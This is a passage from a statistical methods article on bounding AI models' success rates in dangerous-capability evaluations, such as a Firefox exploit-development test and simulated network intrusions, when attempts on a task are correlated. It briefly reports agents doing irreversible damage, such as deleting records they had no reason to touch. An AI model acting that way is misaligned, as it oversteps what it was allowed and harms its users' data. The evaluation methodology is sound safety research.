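| Worst case for this ρ | 4.6% | 0.07% | 5% |

Kaur is right that the effective sample size doesn't give an exact bound, but in this example its bound is either very cautious or almost exactly right. The beta-binomial bound can fail more than five times as often as it should, which is a more serious error than excess caution when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The worst-case formula uses the same ρ, requires no other assumptions about the tasks and takes no longer to calculate, so it is the better choice unless there is separate evidence for a beta distribution.

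All of these failure rates assume that the evaluator knows ρ. Simulations of surveys suggest that knowing ρ matters more than the choice of interval. In *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) tested eight types of interval, including Clopper-Pearson, on artificial populations. They drew 10,000 samples for each of 648 combinations of sample size, cluster size, correlation and other settings. When they estimated the design effect directly from a clustered sample, every type of interval missed the true proportion too often. The main cause was error in the estimated effective sample size, and most of the intervals did much better when the true effective sample size was used.

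The CDC, which publishes the health statistics, considers the Korn-Graubard interval generally conservative, and these findings qualify that view. They don't settle the case of no successes, because Franco and colleagues excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero. The simulations also didn't test a mixture of impossible and solvable tasks, because the artificial populations followed beta distributions within each stratum.

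### Firefox exploits in 250 attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test in which models tried to turn crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working attacks. According to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on the card, each model made five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash, or 250 in all. To succeed fully, a model had to run its own code and copy a secret file. The test environment left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so a full success alone would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

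Claude Sonnet 4.6 made some progress in 4.4% of its attempts but never achieved full code execution. For these 50 categories, the naive binomial upper bound on its full-success rate is 1.2%. Generalizing to other crashes of this kind requires one of the higher bounds.

| Upper bound for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Worst case for this ρ | 2.2% | 4.2% |
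| Effective sample size | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| No assumption about ρ | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The choice of method matters much less here than in the example evaluation. With a quarter as many attempts but two and a half times as many tasks, the bound that needs no assumption about ρ falls from 13.9% to 5.8%. The evaluator would lose little by reporting it and would avoid any argument about the correlation.

Claude Opus 4.6 achieved full code execution in two of 250 attempts (0.8%), which gives a naive upper bound of 2.5%. For a bound without assumptions about ρ, the evaluator can count how many of the 50 crash categories had at least one success, because a model's chance of succeeding on a single attempt is never higher than its chance of succeeding at least once in five. That upper bound is 12.1% if the two successes came from different categories and 9.1% if they came from the same one. The overall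 success rate doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a report also needs to give the number of successes for each task.

These bounds treat the 50 categories as independent draws from a wider population of crashes. If several categories lead to the same underlying bug, there are fewer than 50 independent trials and the bounds should be higher. The bounds also apply only to the models tested. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4% of its attempts at the same crashes.

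When an evaluation has only one task, using the effective sample size can make the upper bound too low. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated corporate network. If another model failed all ten, the upper bound on its success rate for that network would be 26%. For a population of similar networks, the bound without assumptions about ρ would be 95%, which is almost uninformative. At ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size of 2.7 would give a bound of 67%, well below the worst case of 85%. If each network were either impossible for the model or as solvable as the other possible ones, the 67% bound could fail about 13% of the time.

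## Estimating the correlation when almost every attempt fails

Any bound between the naive 0.30% and the assumption-free 13.9% depends on the value of ρ. Evaluators normally estimate ρ from the attempts by checking whether success rates differ between tasks by more than chance would explain. That requires successes, but a test of a dangerous capability may produce none, or only one or two.

### Two estimators

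Observed success rates vary more than the underlying probabilities do. Milletarì and Kundu point out that even tasks with identical probabilities can have different success rates after a limited number of attempts. The usual estimator of ρ, from the analysis of variance (ANOVA), subtracts this chance variation. Let p̂_i be the share of attempts at task i that succeed, and p̂ the share over all tasks. The mean squares between and within tasks are

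MSB = m Σ(p̂_i − p̂)² / (J − 1) and MSW = m Σ p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) / [J(m − 1)].

On average, MSW equals E[p_i(1 − p_i)], the chance variance of one attempt. MSB equals the same quantity plus m times Var(p_i). Their difference therefore estimates m Var(p_i), while MSB + (m − 1)MSW estimates m times the total variance, μ(1 − μ). Dividing one by the other gives

ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (m − 1)MSW].

The numerator and denominator are each right on average, but their ratio tends to be too low, because an MSB that is too high raises the ratio by less than an MSB that is too low by the same amount lowers it. *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient* (Atenafu, Hamid and colleagues, 2012) reports the size of this bias in simulations with continuous outcomes. With 10 clusters and a true correlation of 0.5, the estimates averaged 0.47 for normally distributed data and 0.44 for skewed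 data. With 50 clusters, the average error was below 3%.

Their correction starts from F = ρ/(1 − ρ), the ratio of between-task to within-task variance. For normally distributed data it has an unbiased estimate,

F̂ = (1/m) × {[J(m − 1) − 2]/[J(m − 1)] × MSB/MSW − 1}.

Converting this back into a correlation, F̂/(1 + F̂), brings back some downward bias, which they approximate with a Taylor series. The corrected estimate is

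[F̂/(1 + F̂)] × exp{½[1/F̂² − 1/(1 + F̂)²] Var(F̂)}.

In the simulations with 10 clusters, it averaged 0.52 for the normal data and 0.48 for the skewed data.

The other common approach fits the beta-binomial model by maximum likelihood. If success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the chance of s successes in m attempts at a task is

P(s) = C(m, s) × B(a + s, b + m − s) / B(a, b),

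where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s attempts out of m, and B is the beta function. The analyst multiplies these chances over all tasks, finds the a and b that make the product largest, and calculates ρ̂ = 1/(a + b + 1). This uses more of the data than two mean squares do, but the result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

Ridout et al. (1999), in *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data*, compared many estimators for yes/no outcomes in an extensive simulation. Several were useful, but those based on extended quasi-likelihood were substantially biased in some circumstances. Extended quasi-likelihood is an approximation used when the full likelihood is unavailable, and Lee (2004), in *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data using extended quasi-likelihood*, generalized it to correlated data. *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*,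 a study of households in Tanzania, used the ANOVA estimator because earlier work had found that it performs well for binary outcomes over a wide range of correlations and cluster sizes.

The ANOVA estimator also suits large AI datasets. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to coding agents in *Continue or Restart?*, using thousands of tasks in each of four settings. With only 20 tasks, the estimate is much less precise, even when successes are common. By a standard variance formula for normally distributed data, an estimate of 0.3 from 20 tasks with 50 attempts each has a standard error of about 0.07.

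### Zero, one and two successes

The table shows the ANOVA estimates for the example evaluation of 20 tasks with 50 attempts each, and for three results that differ from it by one or two successes.

| Result of 1,000 attempts | MSB | MSW | Estimated ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No success | 0 | 0 | 0/0 | Undefined |
| One success | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0 | 1 |
| Two successes on one task | 0.00400 | 0.00196 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
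| Two successes on different tasks | 0.00189 | 0.00200 | −0.001 | 0.95 |

If no attempt succeeds, the outcomes don't vary and the formula divides zero by zero. If one attempt succeeds, its task has a success rate of 2% and the other nineteen have a rate of zero. Both mean squares then equal 1/n, whatever the number of tasks or attempts, so the estimated correlation is zero. An evaluator who accepted that estimate would treat the attempts as independent and report the naive bound for one success in a thousand trials, 0.47%. Without any assumption about ρ, the bound after a success on one task in twenty is 21.6%.

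The reason becomes clear if the numerator is rewritten in terms of pairs of attempts:

MSB − MSW = m × (share of same-task pairs in which both succeed − share of different-task pairs in which both succeed).

The thousand attempts form 24,500 pairs on the same task and 475,000 pairs on different tasks. If only one attempt succeeds, the share of pairs in which both attempts succeed is zero in both groups. Only a pair of successes on the same task can raise the estimate above zero. If all k successes fall on one task, the estimate is (k − 1)/(m − 1), which is the success rate among that task's attempts after setting aside one success. An estimate of 0.3 would take about sixteen successes on one task.

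The bias correction does not solve this problem. With two successes on one task, it raises the estimate from 0.020 to 0.025. With one success, F̂ is slightly negative and the main formula does not work. Atenafu and colleagues give a different version for small F, but its result still rounds to zero. With no successes, MSB/MSW is still undefined.

Maximum likelihood has the same difficulty, but it also shows how few values of ρ the data rule out. For each ρ in the next table, the calculation uses the mean success rate that makes the result most likely, then divides the resulting likelihood by the highest likelihood that any ρ achieves. A ratio near 1 means that this ρ explains the result almost as well as the best one.

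| Result of 1,000 attempts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One success | 1 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Two successes on one task | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Two successes on different tasks | 1 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

If a thousand attempts all fail, every value of ρ fits perfectly with a mean success rate of zero, so the likelihood gives no basis for choosing among them. A single success favours ρ = 0, but only weakly, because even when tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution with ρ = 0.3 and a very low mean, about 29% of the tasks with any success in fifty attempts have exactly one.

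Two successes on the same task give an ANOVA estimate of only 0.020 for the correlation, but they fit a correlation of 0.7 better than independence. The most likely value under the beta-binomial model is between 0.04 and 0.05, about twice the ANOVA estimate. Two successes on different tasks are stronger evidence against a high correlation, because a high correlation would usually have produced more successes on at least one of the two tasks.

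### An estimate of zero is not evidence of independence

Bay and Yearick warn that the ANOVA estimate can be small or negative when a model fails every attempt at many of the problems, and they recommend replacing negative values with zero. This does little harm when successes are plentiful and ρ really is small, but after only one or two successes in a thousand attempts, zero is the least cautious value available.

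Medical researchers face the same problem with rare outcomes. In *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes*, Pagel, Prost and colleagues (2011) estimated correlations from five trials in Bangladesh, India and Malawi. A single maternal death could change the estimate greatly. In one Malawian trial, with 42 maternal deaths among 12,499 births, two standard methods gave correlations of 0.00031 and 0.00333. With an average of about 417 births per area, these imply design effects of 1.1 and 2.4.

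They also simulated trials in which births were independent and 0.3% of mothers died. In a quarter of the simulations with 32 areas of 800 births each, the estimated variation in death rates between areas was more than 26% of the average rate, although the true rate was the same in every area. Rare events can therefore make estimates of the correlation too high as well as too low. Pagel and colleagues advise planning trials with a range of values.

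Some researchers decline to interpret a zero. In *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, a review of heart problems in children, seven of the ten groups of patients had no cases. The standard measure of variation between groups was 0%, but the researchers did not take this as evidence that the groups were alike. More elaborate models can fail to produce an estimate. In *A cluster feasibility trial to explore the uptake and use of e-cigarettes*, the researchers planned to estimate the correlation with a logistic model, but the software could not fit it to the small sample, so they used a simpler formula, the Fleiss-Cuzick estimator. For one success in the example evaluation, that formula gives −0.001.

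### Reporting a range or making no assumption

An evaluator who cannot estimate ρ can report the bound for several values. For the thousand failures, the worst-case bound rises from 0.85% at ρ = 0.05 to 10.2% at ρ = 0.7. Reporting this range shows the uncertainty that the data leave, but if the true correlation is above the highest value reported, every bound in the range is too low. Readers may also remember only the lowest bound.

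The 13.9% bound avoids the problem because it assumes nothing about ρ and requires only that the tasks be independent draws from the population. An evaluator who can't rule out a correlation of 0.7 could assume ρ ≤ 0.7, but that lowers the bound only to 10.2%, which hardly justifies an assumption that can't be tested with the data. Ruling out correlations above 0.3 would lower the bound to 4.6%, but the evidence for that limit has to come from outside the data.

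### Borrowing a correlation

When successes are rare, evaluators can use a value of ρ estimated where they are common, such as on easier tasks of the same kind or with a more capable model on the same tasks. Planners of medical trials routinely borrow estimates from earlier studies. Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, say that taking a single estimate from an earlier study is the usual and easiest method, but not a robust one.

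A correlation borrowed from easier tasks may be too low for the hard ones. The model may be able to solve all the easy tasks, whereas the hard ones may divide into a few that it can solve and many that it can't. A correlation borrowed from a more capable model comes from the right tasks, but that model's success probabilities are different. Bay and Yearick compared two Llama 3 models and found that the larger one had a lower correlation on school mathematics problems (0.41 against 0.47) but a higher one on competition problems (0.61 against 0.48). The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict.

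Suppose the evaluator borrows ρ = 0.3, close to the 0.304 that Mustahsan and colleagues found for GPT-4o on hard GAIA questions. The same variance formula, which Tishkovskaya and colleagues also use, gives the GPT-4o estimate a standard error of about 0.06, so sampling error alone allows values from about 0.18 to 0.43. Changing the model can shift the correlation more than this, since it was twice as high for GPT-5 on the same questions. The next table shows the bounds if the borrowed value is wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

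| True ρ | Beta-binomial | Effective sample size | Worst case for this ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.1% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 (borrowed) | 1.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 8.7% | 8.8% |

With many attempts per task, each task counts for about 1/ρ independent trials, so the rule of three gives a bound of about 3ρ/J for J tasks. Halving or doubling the borrowed value of ρ therefore roughly halves or doubles the bound.

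If the true correlation is 0.15, the evaluator who reports 4.6% has been too cautious. But if it is 0.6, a model with a mean success rate just above 4.6% could fail all thousand attempts 21% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. It is therefore safer to borrow a correlation from the upper end of the plausible range.

Combining several sources makes a borrowed value less dependent on any one of them. When Tishkovskaya and colleagues were planning a trial on incontinence after stroke, their feasibility study of 12 clusters and 413 patients had produced an estimate of 0.00, which they considered too imprecise to use alone. They combined 34 estimates from 16 trials, and eight team members weighted each one by its relevance. An evaluator could do the same with correlations from several models and task sets. The weights would still be a matter of judgement, and studies of other capabilities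 might all be wrong in the same direction.

### Partial credit from milestones

If a model never completes a task, evaluators can estimate the correlation between attempts from whether each attempt reaches an early milestone. As the Gaussian and coin-toss examples showed, this estimate can be too high or too low for the full task.

Another approach bounds the chance of passing each milestone and combines the results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method in which evaluators start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone, so it needn't complete the earlier steps first. The paper considers four milestones with ten failed attempts at each. If every failure in deployment would send the agent back to the beginning, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 milestone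 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only ten milestone attempts.

Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the evaluation does not test it. The assumption can fail when milestones are correlated. Suppose some hidden factor makes every attempt succeed in a tenth of campaigns and fail in all the others. The agent has a 10% chance of passing each of two milestones in a fresh campaign. Multiplying these gives 1%, but the agent passes both in 10% of campaigns. Differences between tasks could have the same effect if the tasks where a model can take the first step are also the ones where it can take the last.

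### Priors on the success rate and the correlation

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for μ and ρ, which describes what the evaluator believed before the test, instead of assuming a single value of ρ. The thousand failures then update that distribution. The next table uses the beta-binomial model, allows ρ to be only 0.05, 0.3 or 0.7, and compares two priors on μ. The uniform prior treats all success rates as equally likely. The other, with density proportional to 1/√μ, gives more weight to rates near zero.

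| Prior on μ | Prior weights on ρ = 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7 | Value that μ is below with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One third each | 4.8% |
| Uniform | 60%, 30%, 10% | 3.7% |
| Proportional to 1/√μ | One third each | 2.6% |
| Proportional to 1/√μ | 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.6% |

None of the four priors is unreasonable, but they give limits that differ by a factor of three on the same data. The highest correlation has a disproportionate influence on the limit. Under the uniform prior on μ, cutting that correlation's weight from a third to a tenth lowers the limit only from 4.8% to 3.7%.

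With the uniform prior on μ and equal weights on ρ, the failures raise the probability of ρ = 0.7 from 33% to about 69%, even though the likelihood alone cannot distinguish the three values. The probability rises because the prior gives substantial weight to high success rates, and a thousand failures are more probable at a high success rate if the correlation is also high. An evaluator who reported 69% as a finding about ρ would mostly be reporting a consequence of the prior on μ.

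Engineers who certify safety-critical software face a similar problem, in which the rare event is a software failure. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) take a few beliefs stated by an assessor and find the least favourable prior consistent with them. After many tests without a failure, two explanations remain: the software is perfect, or the tests are perfectly correlated and would all have had the same result. If the assessor is initially 70% confident that the software is perfect and gives positive correlation a 10% chance, no number of failure-free tests can guarantee more than about 87.5% confidence that the software meets its reliability target.

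If the assessor believes only that failures are very rare, and gives no weight to the possibility of perfection, long runs without a failure eventually reduce this guaranteed confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, by the same researchers, concludes that assuming independent tests can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". In the AI evaluation, further failures on the same twenty tasks likewise cannot show whether the model lacks the capability or the sample missed the tasks it can solve.

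A hierarchical Bayesian model can take its prior for one group of tasks from the results of other groups, which *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes as partial pooling. This makes the use of other groups' results explicit and includes the uncertainty it introduces in the estimate. But if every attempt in the group of interest fails, the other groups and the prior determine the estimate of ρ for that group. The evaluator still has to justify treating the groups as similar.

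### Rerunning solved tasks and adding new ones

When a model succeeds at a task even once, the evaluator can rerun that task to estimate the model's success probability more precisely. One success in fifty attempts gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.05% to 10.6%, and several hundred new attempts would narrow this considerably. The new attempts could also reveal a mistake in the original run. If the model succeeded in 40% of them, a single success in the first fifty would have been practically impossible for independent attempts under the same conditions.

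Rerunning the task provides much less information about ρ. In a beta population with ρ = 0.3 and a low mean, tasks with one success in fifty attempts have an average success probability of only about 2%. Reruns are more informative if the first round used one attempt per task, because the retry formula then applies. But one solved task is still only one draw from the solvable part of the population, and it may be much easier or harder than the rest.

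With more tasks, the evaluator has less need to know ρ. If 64 tasks produce no successes, the assumption-free bound is 4.6%, even with only one attempt per task. This matches the worst-case bound from twenty tasks with a borrowed correlation of 0.3. Spreading the original thousand attempts over 100 tasks would give an assumption-free bound of 3.0%. A thousand tasks with one attempt each would give 0.30%, the same as the naive bound, which would then also be valid for the population of tasks.

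New tasks may be too expensive to write and check, and they have to be independent draws from the same population. If an evaluator makes 100 tasks by writing ten variants of each of ten base tasks, and the model can solve either all the variants of a base task or none, the evaluation contains only ten independent draws. The assumption-free bound is then 26%, which is higher than the bound from the original twenty tasks.

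## How large the correlation has been found to be

Most published correlations for AI agents lie between 0.5 and 0.8. At ten attempts per task, these values give design effects of 5.5 to 8.2, so for estimating the population mean, ten attempts at a task are equivalent to between one and two independent attempts. Nearly all the measurements come from tasks at which the models often succeed.

### Sixty-four attempts per question

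In October 2025, Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. GAIA sorts its questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools they need. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Runs that exceeded 120 seconds or failed for technical reasons counted as wrong.

| GAIA level | GPT-4o accuracy | ρ | Design effect at 10 attempts | GPT-5 accuracy | ρ | Design effect at 10 attempts |
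|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 6.0 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 8.0 |
| 2 (86 questions) | 23.2% | 0.662 | 7.0 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 7.7 |
| 3 (26 questions) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 3.7 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 6.7 |

They also compared more models on 50 randomly chosen questions from GAIA and 50 from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. Each model again made 64 attempts per question. Only the OpenAI and Claude models could search the web.

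| Model | GAIA accuracy | ρ | Design effect at 10 attempts | FRAMES accuracy | ρ | Design effect at 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 0.745 | 7.7 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.6% | 0.671 | 7.0 | 63.5% | 0.735 | 7.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 39.7% | 0.756 | 7.8 | 66.4% | 0.689 | 7.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 32.3% | 0.738 | 7.6 | 68.4% | 0.655 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 0.772 | 7.9 | 62.3% | 0.713 | 7.4 |
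| Qwen3-235B | 13.0% | 0.736 | 7.6 | 34.2% | 0.617 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.3% | 0.699 | 7.3 | 44.8% | 0.663 | 7.0 |

Small differences between the estimates in these tables could easily be sampling error. By the usual formula for normally distributed data, an estimate from 50 questions has a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05, even with 64 attempts at each question. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03, which takes about 100 questions at ρ = 0.7, however many times the model attempts each one. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5 (0.496) and GPT-4o (0.735) on FRAMES.

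### Why the estimates fall as attempts are added

Mustahsan and colleagues also calculated the ICC from fewer attempts. For GPT-4o on Level 2, it fell from 0.706 with two attempts per question to 0.662 with 64. Early estimates were too high for all six combinations of model and level. Mustahsan and colleagues call the decline regression to the mean and explain that a few attempts overstate how much the questions differ, but chance alone should make some early estimates too low.

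Their formula causes the fall. It takes the variance of the observed success rates as the between-question variance, without subtracting the part that comes from chance. With m attempts per question, that part is the within-question variance divided by m. If the true correlation is ρ, the formula should therefore give approximately

[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / [1 + (1 − ρ)/m].

Solving for ρ from the published value of 0.662 at 64 attempts gives ρ = 0.660. With that single value, the expression reproduces the rest of the series almost exactly.

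| Attempts per question | Published ICC, GPT-4o, Level 2 | Predicted from ρ = 0.660 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 0.689 | 0.687 |
| 8 | 0.675 | 0.674 |
| 16 | 0.668 | 0.667 |
| 32 | 0.665 | 0.664 |
| 64 | 0.662 | 0.662 |

The same calculation predicts the two-attempt figure to within about 0.01 in four of the other five series. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where it predicts 0.479 but the published figure is 0.428. That series has only 26 questions and few correct answers, so a larger error is expected.

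The bias is less than 0.01 at 64 attempts, so it hardly affects the main results. It matters more for o4-mini deep research, a slower agent that made only eight attempts per question. Correcting for the bias lowers that agent's published values from 0.664 to about 0.65 on FRAMES and from 0.621 to about 0.60 on GAIA.

It also undermines the paper's advice on how many attempts to make. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because the ICC stops changing at about those numbers. The ICC levels off mostly because its bias stops changing, and the ANOVA estimator removes that bias at any number of attempts. With 86 questions and ρ = 0.66, that estimator has a standard error of about 0.06 with two attempts per question and 0.035 with 64, so making 32 times as many attempts reduces the error by less than half.

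### Two margins of error for the same accuracy

The paper contains another inconsistency, which matters more to anyone who copies its methods. It calculates the standard error of an accuracy with the formula for independent trials, √[μ̂(1 − μ̂)/n], where μ̂ is the observed accuracy and n counts every attempt. For GPT-4o on Level 1, with 53 × 64 = 3,392 attempts, this formula gives a 95% margin of ±1.4 percentage points, but the interval in the results is 14.0% to 31.4%, or ±8.7 points.

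The printed interval must come from a different calculation. The variance between the 53 question averages is 0.100, so the standard error of their mean is √(0.100/53), or 4.3 points. Multiplying by 2.01, the value from Student's t distribution for 53 questions, gives 8.7 points. The same steps reproduce the printed intervals for both models on Level 3.

The wider interval is the right one for a claim about questions like these. It is about six times as wide as the one the formula gives. The square of that ratio is 38, close to the design effect of 36 that ρ = 0.561 implies at 64 attempts. The published intervals therefore allow for the correlation, but a reader who applied the published formula to a new evaluation would get intervals that ignore it.

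### Coding and computer-use agents

Software tasks give some of the highest correlations. Srinivasan and colleagues used 147,002 recorded runs in which agents tried to fix issues in public code repositories. The agents combined three models with two scaffolds (software that gives a model its tools and instructions), OpenHands and SWE-agent. All four ICCs were above 0.7.

The rest of the variance is between attempts at the same issue, and the successful attempts were hard to tell from the failed ones. After 20,000 tokens, when most agents in the largest collection had already run tests, a monitor trained to predict failure ranked them no better than chance.

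Other papers publish no ICC but do report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. The gain from a second attempt is the chance that the first fails and the second succeeds, E[p_i(1 − p_i)], which equals (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ). Therefore

ρ = 1 − (pass@2 − pass@1) / [μ(1 − μ)],

where pass@1 is μ. For example, *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the scaffold, reports six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues. The agent solved 17.94% of issues on one attempt and 23.89% within two, which gives ρ ≈ 0.60.

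Bjarnason and colleagues instead report success rates within five attempts. DeepSWE, a model trained for coding, had a success rate of 34.4% on one attempt and 52.9% within five when run with the R2E-Gym scaffold. These rates imply ρ = 0.62 if success probabilities follow a beta distribution across tasks. Under the same assumption, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts, 15.5%, implies ρ = 0.56, so the beta distribution fits only approximately.

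For the small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, variation within tasks accounted for 34% of the binomial variance. The other 66% came from differences between tasks, so ρ ≈ 0.66.

The highest value, ρ = 0.93, comes from GPT-6 Astra's five runs on 50 computer-use tasks in *cua-speedrun*. The model passed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, so the ANOVA formula uses MSB = 0.537 and MSW = 0.008. With a faster connection to the computer, it passed 40 tasks every time and failed five every time. Of the other five tasks, it failed four just once each and passed the last just once, which gives ρ = 0.83.

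| Agent | Tasks and attempts | Success rate | ρ | Design effect at 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder (Srinivasan and colleagues) | 6,306 tasks, about 11 attempts each | Not given | 0.797 | 8.2 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 (same) | 7,885 tasks | Not given | 0.768 | 7.9 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 (same) | 14,142 tasks | Not given | 0.713 | 7.4 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 (same) | 14,716 tasks, about 2 attempts each | Not given | 0.815 | 8.3 |
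| Gemma 4 E4B (*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*) | 128 × 8 | 19.5% | 0.66, calculated | 6.9 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 (*SWE-agent*) | SWE-bench Lite × 6 | 17.9% | 0.60, calculated | 6.4 |
| R2E-Gym, DeepSWE (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 500 × 10 | 34.4% | 0.56 to 0.62, calculated | 6.0 to 6.6 |
| nano-agent, Devstral-2 (same) | 500 × 10 | 63.5% | 0.71 to 0.73, calculated | 7.4 to 7.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard connection (*cua-speedrun*) | 50 × 5 | 87.2% | 0.93, calculated | 9.4 |
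| GPT-6 Astra, fast connection (same) | 50 × 5 | 86.8% | 0.83, calculated | 8.5 |

These values are higher than most of those Bay and Yearick found for mathematics problems, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.61 and give design effects of 4.6 to 6.5.

### Rare damage and other outcomes

The correlation can be lower when the outcome is not task completion. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often agents did irreversible damage in simulated business software, for example by deleting records they had no reason to touch. A program detected the damage by comparing the database before and after each run. Nine models attempted 20 tasks, usually 8 or 16 times each.

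For five of the models, 48 of 1,088 runs (4.4%) caused damage. Khurdi treats each model-task pair as a group and estimates an ICC of 0.212, which gives a design effect of 2.9 at ten attempts per pair. For the four models used to develop the test, the estimated ICC is 0.124, which gives a design effect of 2.1.

For only the pairs with some damage, Khurdi also gives an estimate of 0.306 for the five models and a negative estimate, set to zero, for the other four. Neither estimate describes the full set of tasks, because selecting pairs by their outcome removes most of the contrast between tasks where damage occurs and tasks where it doesn't.

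The estimate of 0.212 depends heavily on the estimation method. The ANOVA estimator, adjusted for unequal numbers of runs, gives 0.38 for the same published counts. For one of the five models, a Mistral model that caused damage in 26 of 208 runs, it gives 0.54. The published figure therefore does not establish that rare outcomes have a correlation of about 0.2.

The choice of tasks may also have lowered the correlation. Khurdi designed them so that damage would be fairly frequent and have intermediate probabilities, since tasks that always or never led to damage could not have shown whether it varied from run to run. Tasks from ordinary use could be more sharply divided between those that nearly always lead to damage and those that almost never do, which would raise the correlation.

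*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated email, calendar and document services. In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 40 tasks 30 times each. Khurdi reports an ICC of 0.48 for the pilot, which would give a design effect of 5.3 with ten attempts per task. This ICC is for numerical scores, which allow partial credit and can be negative for harmful actions, so the ICC for pass/fail results may be different.

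In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers. Each model answered each of 120 prompts five times, and 25.8% of the 2,400 responses named a person. The ICC within prompts was 0.258. With 20 responses per prompt across the four models, the design effect was 5.9 and the effective sample size was 407. With ten responses per prompt, the design effect would be 3.3.

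That ICC probably understates how similar one model's answers to a prompt are, because it averages over all 190 pairs of responses to the prompt, and 150 of those pairs come from two different models. The models' overall rates of naming someone ranged from 9.3% to 38.0%.

### What moves the correlation

A model with a low success rate can still have a high correlation. On the GAIA sample, Qwen3-235B was right only 13.0% of the time but had an ICC of 0.736, almost the same as that of GPT-5, which was right 59.4% of the time. On Level 3, however, GPT-4o had both a low accuracy (6.6%) and a low ICC (0.304).

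A more capable model can have a higher or lower correlation than a less capable one. GPT-5's was higher than GPT-4o's at every GAIA level but lower on FRAMES. Improvement can raise ρ by turning tasks that a model sometimes solves into tasks it always solves, and can lower ρ by turning tasks it never solves into tasks it occasionally solves.

The scaffold, which is the software around a model, can affect ρ as much as the model does. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified with the nano-agent scaffold, and ρ was about 0.72. With R2E-Gym at temperature 0, it solved 35.4% on one attempt and 60.3% within five, which implies a ρ of about 0.50. The temperature also differed slightly, but temperature had almost no effect on Devstral-2's success rate with either scaffold.

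Giving a model a new tool doesn't always change the correlation much. Web search raised GPT-4o's accuracy on FRAMES from 38.2% to 63.5%, but its ICC only from 0.712 to 0.735.

**Temperature.** If attempts at temperature 0 were identical, ρ would be 1, but in runs of DeepSWE with nano-agent it was about 0.69. At temperature 1 it was about 0.77. These estimates come from the variance of the score across repeated runs of the same 500 tasks, which is (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ)/500, where μ is the mean score. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 percentage points at both temperatures, and the mean score was 20.4% at temperature 0 and 31.4% at temperature 1. Each standard deviation comes from only ten runs and could easily be off by a quarter, so the difference between the two correlations is little evidence that temperature affects ρ.

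Official difficulty labels may explain little of the variation between tasks. In the GAIA results, differences between the three difficulty levels account for only about 2% of the between-question variance for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-4o. Sampling a fixed number of questions from each level would therefore hardly reduce the design effect.

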